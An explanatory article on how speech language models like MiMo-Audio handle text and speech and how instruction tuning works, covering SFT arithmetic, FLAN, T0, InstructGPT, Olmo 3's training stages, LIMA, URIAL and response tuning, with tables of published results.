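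Many of the extra tokens describe the voice and the recording conditions, which are hard to predict and irrelevant to most requests. Using fewer tokens reduces the compute needed for training but discards detail, and a language model can't learn to represent a voice that its tokens leave out. Xiaomi converted English recordings into tokens and back, then measured how similar the voice was to the original, with 1 as the maximum. Its own tokenizer scored 0.85. The tokenizer of another speech model, GLM-4-Voice, which uses about a ninth as much data per second, scored 0.12.

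### Speech with and without a text stream

One remedy is to have the model generate text along with speech. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, tested how much this helps by training three versions of a small model on the same data, about 10,000 hours of speech or its transcripts. The first version continued transcripts as text, and the second continued speech using only the speech so far. The third also continued speech, but it generated text slightly ahead of the speech.

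The models then continued prompts of about three seconds. Chou and colleagues transcribed the spoken continuations and had a larger text model, OLMo 3 7B, predict each token. They reported the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 50 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely tokens. The table shows results for prompts from the same kind of source as the training speech.

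| Training speech | Text only | Speech with text | Speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied real-world recordings | 30.2 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| Audiobooks | 36.2 | 62.3 | 160.9 |
| Web text read by a synthetic voice | 31.4 | 48.3 | 230.4 |

The text stream closed 64% to 78% of the gap in average loss between speech-only and text-only models. It received a transcript of the prompt, which may have given it an advantage, but it also did far better than speech alone without a prompt. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of coherence, since dull, predictable text also scores well.

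The text stream hardly changed which short sequences of speech sounds the models produced, so the speech-only model had already learned much about how sounds follow one another. It mainly lacked the ability to form coherent sentences. For the model trained and tested on real-world recordings, the text stream also reduced the similarity between the voice in the prompt and the voice in the continuation from 0.47 to 0.41, and slightly reduced predicted audio quality.

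More speech data reduced the speech-only model's disadvantage, but slowly. Increasing its training data from 10,000 to 45,000 hours lowered its perplexity on real-world recordings from 182 to 149, in a comparison that used a slightly different set of continuations. Llama-Mimi, a published speech-only model with 7.5 billion parameters and 240,000 hours of training speech, reached 52.6. The small model with a text stream reached 52.7 with 0.46 billion parameters and 10,000 hours, but Llama-Mimi did better on prompts from other sources.

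All three versions started from the same pretrained text model, so even the speech-only one had learned from text. The experiment shows the value of continuing to use text during speech training. It doesn't test whether any of the models would carry out a request, since they only had to continue a recording.

### What MiMo-Audio's base model does with examples

Xiaomi used much more speech. It started with a text base model of 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining it on more than 100 million hours of audio, including podcasts, audiobooks, news and conference recordings. A small network shortens the sequences by combining the tokens from every four frames into one patch, so the language model processes 6.25 patches per second of audio instead of 200 tokens.

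The first stage of training used 2.6 trillion tokens, counting each patch as one token, and taught the model to understand speech. The second used 5 trillion and added speech output. When the model speaks, it alternates between five text tokens and five patches until the text is finished, so the text helps guide its speech. In the loss, each text token has a weight of 100, while the eight tokens for a frame of sound have weights from 12 down to 1.

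Xiaomi tested the base model by putting examples in its prompt. For voice conversion, the prompt contained 16 pairs of recordings in which two people spoke the same sentence. The model was then given a new sentence from the first person and had to produce it in the second person's voice. It could also translate spoken English into spoken Chinese after 16 examples. Xiaomi reports that these abilities were negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training and then rose sharply. It calls this a "GPT-3 moment" for speech, referring to the text model that made learning from examples in the prompt widely known.

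The sharp rise may be partly due to the scoring, because a test can count a garbled answer as wrong even when the model is getting closer to a right one. Xiaomi says the training data did not include voice conversion or tasks such as changing a speaker's style. For removing noise and changing emotion or speaking rate, it provides recordings rather than scores.

The clearest measurements come from SpeechMMLU, a set of 8,549 multiple-choice questions in 34 subjects that Xiaomi converted into synthetic speech. Each prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions that MiMo-Audio and the base versions of three other open models answered correctly.

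| Question and answer | MiMo-Audio | Step-Audio2-mini | Kimi-Audio | Baichuan-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, written answer | 72.5 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Spoken question, written answer | 69.5 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 29.9 |
| Written question, spoken answer | 71.5 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Spoken question, spoken answer | 69.1 | 51.8 | 11.8 | 31.9 |

MiMo-Audio scored only 3.4 points lower when both question and answer were spoken than when both were written. Kimi-Audio, however, failed to turn what it represented into spoken answers. It answered most spoken questions correctly in writing, so it represented both the questions and their answers. But it got none of the written questions right when it answered in speech, although guessing among four options would give about 25%.

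### What happens without examples

These scores don't measure how MiMo-Audio's base model responds to a request without examples. Five questions with answers indicate both that the model should answer and what an answer looks like. Xiaomi's only tests of the base model without examples gave it the start of a recording to continue. According to *MiMo-Audio*, the model continued a debate with two speakers who kept to their positions, and added audience cheers to a talk show. It might likewise continue a spoken request for a tiramisu recipe with a recipe, or with more of the conversation the request seemed to come from. Xiaomi published no figures on how often each happens.

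The base model also had some exposure to instructions during pretraining, which included transcription, reading text aloud, describing audio, and producing speech that matched a written instruction about style.

Xiaomi then tuned all the model's weights on 100 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as in audio pretraining. The corpus covered transcription, reading aloud, speech in a requested style, questions about audio, and both spoken and written dialogue. For questions about audio, Xiaomi combined public datasets and used a language model to correct labels and vary the tasks. For spoken dialogue, it rewrote written conversations in different styles and used a speech synthesiser trained on over 7 million hours to read them in many voices.

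The tuned model can take requests directly. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, it scored 72.9% with written answers and 60.2% with spoken ones, higher than any other open model in the comparison. It also scored highest among the open models on MultiChallenge Audio, which tests longer conversations, but with only 15.2% for written answers and 10.1% for spoken ones.

Only one test, MMAU, gives scores for both versions. It consists of questions about speech, environmental sounds and music.

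| MMAU questions | Base model, with examples | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Environmental sounds | 65.2 | 82.6 |
| Music | 65.3 | 73.7 |
| Overall | 66.0 | 74.9 |

On speech, the base model with examples did almost as well as the tuned model, so tuning seems mainly to have removed the need for examples. The larger gains on sounds and music could mean that the tuning data taught the model something new, or that five examples were too few to bring out what the model already represented. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, partly because the two versions received different prompts.

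Tuning did not make the model reliable. Xiaomi reports that it follows system prompts and controls its speaking style inconsistently, and often mispronounces formulas. It also transcribes less accurately than older, specialised models. On clean LibriSpeech recordings it got 3.5% of words wrong, while wav2vec 2.0 had reached 1.8% in 2020, using an output layer that could only transcribe and a separate language model.

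## How does instruction tuning work, step by step?

Instruction tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on different text. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a post by the developer who led that model's post-training for code, mentions only two other differences: settings such as the learning rate, and the chat template.

### One training step

Suppose the training pair is the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and the response "Beat the eggs", which is short to keep the arithmetic short. A program puts the pair into the chat template. The formatted text contains, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-sequence token.

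A base model has rarely or never seen these markers, so at first they do little to prompt an answer. *Olmo 3* reports that in reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, plain prompts worked far better than the usual template, because the model's training data had left out most special formatting.

The loss usually counts only the response, averaged over its tokens:

loss = −(1/n) [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

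Here x is everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, ending with the end-of-sequence token. Pretraining would also include the request in the loss. Excluding it concentrates the training on answering, since the user will supply the requests.

In the example, n is 4. Suppose the base model ignores the markers and assigns the same probabilities as in the earlier tiramisu example, with one opening word for each kind of continuation: 0.60 for "Give" (another request), 0.25 for "Yum" (a remark) and 0.15 for "Beat" (a recipe). It computes these probabilities from logits by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

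The gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as a number in the network rises. For the loss on one token, the slope for each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the right token. The slopes are therefore 0.60 for "Give", 0.25 for "Yum" and −0.85 for "Beat". Training moves against the slope, so a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Give" by 0.60 and that of "Yum" by 0.25, and raises that of "Beat" by 0.85. The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.22 and 0.40, so a recipe is now slightly more likely than another request.

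The table applies the same step to all four tokens, assuming for simplicity that each of the last three has only one rival.

| Token in the response | Main rival | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat | Give | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| the | some | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| eggs | cream | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| End of sequence | Give | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The loss falls from 1.48 to 0.64, and the probability of the whole response rises from 0.3% to 7.9%. The end-of-sequence token in the last row matters because without it, a model could learn to write a recipe and then go on to write the user's next request.

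Real training can't set the logits directly, because they depend on billions of weights that all positions share. It computes the slope of the loss for every weight and changes each one slightly:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Each training step averages the slopes over many examples and is much smaller than the one above. The effects of particular words, such as "eggs", vary between examples. But every example makes the model more likely to begin an answer after the assistant's marker and to stop when the answer is complete.

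Training also changes how the model processes requests, even though the loss covers only the response, because the probabilities the model assigns to the response depend on its internal states for the request. This fits Laubrock's finding that much of tuning's effect on authorship judgments was in the internal states for the question.

### Research tasks rewritten as instructions

Early instruction tuning used research datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. In 2021, two groups rewrote such datasets as instructions and tested whether a model trained on some kinds of task could do others.

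In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Most described the original task, but up to three reversed it, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. Tuning used about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), or 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus.

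To make sure the test tasks were new to the model, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters and held out whole clusters. A model tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had not trained on any inference dataset. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This comparison used whichever wording of each instruction had worked best on separate validation data.

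In further experiments, performance on three held-out task clusters generally improved as the number of training clusters rose from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, though adding sentiment analysis helped little. Models trained without instructions, either on bare inputs and outputs or on inputs labelled only with the task and dataset names, did substantially worse on new tasks.

The effect also depended on model size. Tuning improved results on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

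The second group, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), got a different result on model size. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, and held four kinds of task out of training. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets despite being about 16 times smaller. Even a version with 3 billion parameters improved.

Webson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. T0 had a different pretraining task and a different architecture, in which one part of the network processed the request and another generated the response. Its instructions were also more varied, because 36 contributors wrote them in whatever style they liked. The smallest InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters, so FLAN's results probably don't reflect a general minimum size.

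Training on more varied wording helped T0. Raising the average number of prompts per dataset from 1 to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and reduced the differences in score between wordings on 7. Adding more datasets also raised the median, but did not consistently make the model less sensitive to wording. GPT-3 could be very sensitive to wording. On one inference dataset, the wording from the GPT-3 paper gave 58.8% accuracy, while nine others had a median of 53%, close to guessing.

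Both groups also found tasks on which instructions did not help. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly consisted of completing a sentence or paragraph. On one of these, HellaSwag, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Webson and colleagues removed the instructions. A base model already continues unfinished passages, so an instruction adds little and may interfere.

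### Demonstrations and preferences

Research datasets covered only a small part of what people wanted from a model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, classification and question answering made up about 18% of the requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI therefore built InstructGPT from customers' requests and the work of about 40 contractors. At first the contractors had to write requests as well as responses, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

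The first stage was SFT on about 13,000 prompts with responses that contractors had written. For the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair, the loss was

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

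The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the reward model gives a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

In the third stage, the model responded to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise was

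r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)]

where p is the current model's probability for the response and p_SFT is that of the model after the first stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model. Without it, training could find strange responses that the reward model scores too highly. OpenAI also mixed in some pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at translation and reading comprehension.

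Each training stage improved the results. Contractors liked GPT-3's responses more when its prompt included examples, but they preferred those of the model after SFT, and liked those of the models after reinforcement learning most. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time. On tasks that required relying on a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

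Many of the judges had also produced the training data, which might have biased the results towards InstructGPT. But contractors who had produced none of that data gave similar verdicts, and the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. The FLAN model's responses won only 29.8% of comparisons with those of the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model's won only 26.8%, so on this measure the kind of example mattered more than the number.

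### What imitation can't teach

In the tiramisu example, the update lowered the probability of every first token except "Beat", including "Whisk", although "Whisk the eggs" is an equally good start. SFT treats the given response as right and every alternative as wrong, so the model can't learn from it that one alternative is nearly as good and another is dangerous. Training on comparisons or rewards can teach this difference because it uses evaluations of several responses to the same request.

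Lower loss on demonstrations doesn't always mean better responses. OpenAI trained on its demonstrations 16 times over. The loss on demonstrations outside the training set was getting worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved the responses, as scored by the reward model and rated by people.

SFT also gives a model little practice in dealing with its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, which someone else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any errors. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so errors and recoveries both affect the reward.

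Good demonstrations can be hard to obtain. A contractor who can't write a good poem may still recognise the better of two poems. A short program can check the answer to a maths problem even if nobody has written out a good solution.

### The stages of Olmo 3

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, a recipe with three stages: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode with two developers of Tülu 3's successors. A year later, the institute used the same stages for Olmo 3, which has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first.

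The SFT data for Instruct consists of about 2.15 million prompts with responses, including 302,000 from real conversations with chatbots, 311,000 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 228,000 examples of using software tools, and 137,000 requests with precise constraints. Much of the rest covers maths, code, science, other languages and safety. People wrote few of the responses. The developers took many from existing datasets or generated them with other models, and replaced older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

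DPO trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ is the worse one, and p₀ is the model's probability before this stage. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. This means that a pair can be useful even if neither response is excellent, as long as they differ in the right way.

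The Instruct version used about 260,000 pairs. In many of them, the better response came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model. Olmo's developers had first tried to improve an older dataset by using stronger models throughout, but the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old data. They think the responses had become too similar in quality. Including a poor response in each pair raised the average to 57.4, and adding the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

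The clearest evidence of what comparisons add to imitation comes from an experiment with the Think version of Olmo. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. DPO with the same responses, each paired with a worse one from the smaller Qwen model, raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the Qwen responses were weaker than the reasoning examples Olmo had already learned from. They didn't test this explanation, and a mismatch in style could have had the same effect.

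In the last stage, the model writes several responses to each of about 172,000 prompts, and automatic checks score them. For maths, a program compares the answer with a known one. For code, it runs tests, and for precise instructions, it checks every constraint. A language model scores ordinary conversation from 0 to 1. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward for responses to the same prompt

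Suppose two of eight responses to a maths problem are right, and each right response earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. RLVR therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

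The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage, in percent.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
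| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The model followed common constraints almost as well after SFT as at the end of training. The later stages mainly improved its reasoning, coding and the appeal of its responses, while its knowledge changed little. RLVR lowered the AlpacaEval score by about ten points. IFBench is a better test than IFEval of how well the model follows new instructions, because the RLVR training prompts included constraints of the same kinds as IFEval's.

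How much the later stages improve a model depends on its SFT data. Think's SFT data came from long reasoning by strong models, and its 32-billion-parameter version already scored 95.6% on MATH after SFT, compared with 96.1% after RLVR. Its IFBench score rose more, from 37.0% after SFT to 47.6% after RLVR. Continuing RLVR for about three times as many steps raised the IFBench score to 68.1%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2% to 69.1%.

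The gains from DPO and RLVR partly overlap. In a comparison on the smaller Think model, the average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with RLVR and 74.1 with both. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The order of the stages isn't fixed. The developers of Apertus 1.5, one of the models that Laubrock studied, put reinforcement learning before DPO.

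### Post-training in late 2026

Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, already a larger role than it had for InstructGPT in 2022. The balance has shifted much further at the leading companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of the combined computing use of Anthropic and OpenAI. The share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These are outside estimates, and the latest figures are projections. But Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, likewise writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) that post-training went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress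 in 18 months.

Most of this growth comes from reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power because the model has to generate its own training data. While training the 32-billion-parameter Think model, Olmo's developers used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to update the weights. Tasks have also become longer. In a Microsoft training run that Lambert describes, the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 exchanges between the model and its software environment.

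The recipe has also changed. On the Interconnects podcast, Lambert describes Olmo 3's three stages as a strong but simple recipe that doesn't represent what the leading companies do. Many 2026 models instead combine several specialists. Developers first train separate models for fields such as maths and coding, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own responses, and training brings its probability for each token closer to the relevant specialist's. This gives feedback on every token, as SFT does, but on text the model wrote itself. Xiaomi used about six specialists for MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten in April. Other developers trained a single model in successive stages, as with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

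SFT is still the first stage in most of these recipes. Finbarr Timbers, who also worked on Olmo 3, says on the podcast that it used to be generally useful, but that in recipes that centre on reinforcement learning it mainly gives the model a starting point. DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes, which now include preferences in the reward.

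## How little training is enough to make a model follow instructions?

Instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts, and the first stage of InstructGPT's training used about 13,000. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups tried to teach models to follow instructions with far less data.

### A thousand selected examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only SFT to tune a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. The dataset contains about 750,000 tokens, so 15 passes over it come to about 11 million, less than a twentieth of what Google used to tune FLAN.

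Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an older collection of research tasks. Zhou and colleagues wrote the other 200. They wanted varied requests but responses in one style, that of a helpful assistant, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

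This design followed from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the paper introduced and other researchers later formalized. If tuning only teaches a model which format to use with users, a small set of examples should be enough.

People then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new requests with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples.

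These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The choice of requests may also have helped LIMA. Team members wrote 230 of the 300 requests. A different group within the team wrote the training examples, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact" between the two groups.

None of the 1,000 examples contained a follow-up question. In ten test conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data reduced this to 1 of 46 turns and raised the share of excellent responses from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so this result is some of the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis.

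Safety improved less. The dataset included 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

The quality of the thousand examples also mattered. In experiments with a smaller model, training on 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange answers did not improve its responses, but training on unfiltered answers lowered their average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

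### Three examples and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for the words that tuning changes. They had a tuned Llama-2 model write responses with greedy decoding, then checked how the base model ranked the token chosen at each position. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The two models differed most at the start of a response.

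This comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is, because at each position it receives everything the tuned model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", the text is already an answer, and the base model only has to continue it. On its own, it might have written another request instead. Hewitt and colleagues add that even a few differences can be hard to get right. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but choosing the other 5% could be very complicated.

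Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect from a prompt. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in general terms, then gives three example requests with carefully written responses. The requests concern renewable energy, a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and ways to torture a friend who stole money. In the last response, the assistant sympathises with the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

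GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the responses to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
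| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary examples, whose answers were plain and short, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18.

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL with more models on MT-Bench. It beat the official tuned version only with Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, and only on the first question of each conversation. Adding examples to the prompt helped up to about 10 to 30, then made little difference.

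Zhao and colleagues also compared putting examples in the prompt with training on the same examples, using sets that ranged from 3 examples to 4,000. With good examples, the two methods scored almost equally on first questions, but training was clearly better on follow-ups. Adding a second exchange to each of URIAL's examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44.

### Training on responses without requests

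Hewitt and colleagues kept the training but removed the requests. Ordinary instruction tuning on k examples minimises

(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

What they call response tuning minimises

(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

The model still gets the markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, but the user's turn is empty. It can learn what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request.

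Models tuned on only the responses in the LIMA dataset, with its 30 dialogues included, did only modestly worse than the same base models tuned on the complete request-response pairs. In direct comparisons with these fully tuned models, the response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time and the response-tuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7%. Without tuning, both had won less than 5%.

The requests could have leaked into the training in two ways. First, the markers contained the words "user" and "assistant", which might have prompted the model to answer. When the letters A and B replaced these words, Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8%. Second, about a tenth of the responses began by restating the request. After GPT-4 rewrote these responses, OLMo had a win rate of 43.3%, though the results varied more between training runs.

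### Why ranking responses correctly is not enough

Response tuning can work only if the base model already links requests to suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with the ranking comparison in which base models did about as well as tuned ones. A model passes for a given pair if

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response is a good answer to a different instruction. The inequality says nothing about all the other text that the model could write.

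The table shows how a model can pass this test without ever answering. The log probabilities are invented, and the three openings are about the same length. The prompt is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu".

| Opening of the continuation | Base model | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "Beat the eggs with the sugar" | −9 | −1 |
| "Loosen the nuts on the wheel" | −16 | −8 |
| "Give me a recipe for cake" | −3 | −7 |

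The base model scores the recipe 7 points higher than the advice about wheels, which makes the recipe e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely. But another request is about 400 times as likely as the recipe, so the model almost never writes either response. Response tuning raises the scores of both responses by 8, since both read like the work of an assistant, and lowers the score of another request by 4. The recipe is still about 1,100 times as likely as the advice about wheels, but its probability is now about 37%. Tuning added a general preference for responses to a model that had already learned in pretraining to match the recipe with tiramisu.

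However, the ranking test is easy because the alternative response is usually about a different subject. A model could pass by giving higher probability to text that shares words with the request. It might do much worse at choosing between a good tiramisu recipe and a bad one. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which tend to be lower for longer texts. This may explain some of the pairs the models got wrong.

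### Training on a single task

If tuning mainly teaches a model what responses look like, training it on the wrong kind of response should give poor results. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning models on five narrow datasets and then giving them the usual variety of requests. The table gives these models' win rates against the models tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
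|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School arithmetic problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in prose, and the model trained on recipes listed states with a hyphen before each, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The arithmetic model wrote in the style of its training data when a request resembled an arithmetic problem. On most other requests, the main trace of its training was that it ended its answer with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its dataset do.

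A likely reason is that training on very different tasks teaches some of the same basic behaviour. A model trained on either poems or arithmetic solutions learns to respond after the assistant's marker and then stop, and it can do the same when asked for a recipe.

Models trained on chess games were the exception, responding to almost everything with another game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because games start in so few ways, often with the move "1. e4". A model can learn to begin with that move whatever the request, and the most likely continuation is then the rest of a game.

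A base model tuned for one narrow purpose may also answer unrelated requests, including harmful ones, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Three hand-written rules

Their last experiment involved no training. They wrote a small program that gives every token a score, r, and combined it with Llama-2-7B:

p_new(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

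Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules' own probabilities are proportional to e^r, so each score multiplies the base model's probability by e^r before the total is adjusted. The program has three rules:

- The score for ending the response rises steadily, by 15 points over 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. "I" loses 5 points, "should" loses 6 and the left angle bracket loses 4. New lines, exclamation marks and the symbols for lists and headings gain 1.
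- Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points.

The first rule keeps the model from running on after it has answered. It multiplies the probability of stopping by 20 at 50 tokens and by about 160,000 at 200 tokens. The second rule makes certain unwanted tokens less likely. The base model often began with "I" or "We" to refuse harmless requests, and it used angle brackets to copy the markers in the template. Suppose it gives "I" a probability of 0.60, the left angle bracket 0.30 and "The" 0.10 as the first token of a response. The second rule multiplies the probability of "I" by e⁻⁵ and that of the bracket by e⁻⁴, which raises the probability of "The" to 0.91.

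The third rule discourages repetition. In the code printed with the paper, it also covers the words of the user's request.

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned Llama-2-7B, about as many as the best single-task version. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. None of the rules depends on what the user wants, so the relevant content must come from the base model.

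### What these win rates leave out

All these comparisons were against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, which is a weak assistant by 2026 standards. A model that wins 43% of the time is nearly as good as that assistant, while one that wins 24% of the time loses about three times in four. Hewitt and colleagues show three responses from the rule-based model and say that only one, an explanation of kickball, is a good answer.

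The untuned models' very low scores also depend on the settings used to generate text. A penalty on repeated tokens was one of the two settings that helped Zhao and colleagues' base models. Hewitt's base models had no such penalty, but the third rule adds one. Some of the apparent effect of very light tuning may therefore come from preventing repetition, which is a simpler problem than following instructions.

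Relying on a judge is another weakness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares two copies of a base model, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 school arithmetic problems. On new arithmetic problems, the LIMA version gave many wrong answers, yet GPT-4o preferred its responses to those of the arithmetic version. A small general dataset can evidently teach a model to write in a way judges like without making it more accurate.

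Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's wrong answer is also hard to interpret. They found passages in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus that give a wrong answer to a question and then explain the mistake, as a textbook might. A base model that writes a wrong answer might be continuing a passage of this kind. Its low score would then reflect the type of document, and a little tuning could raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

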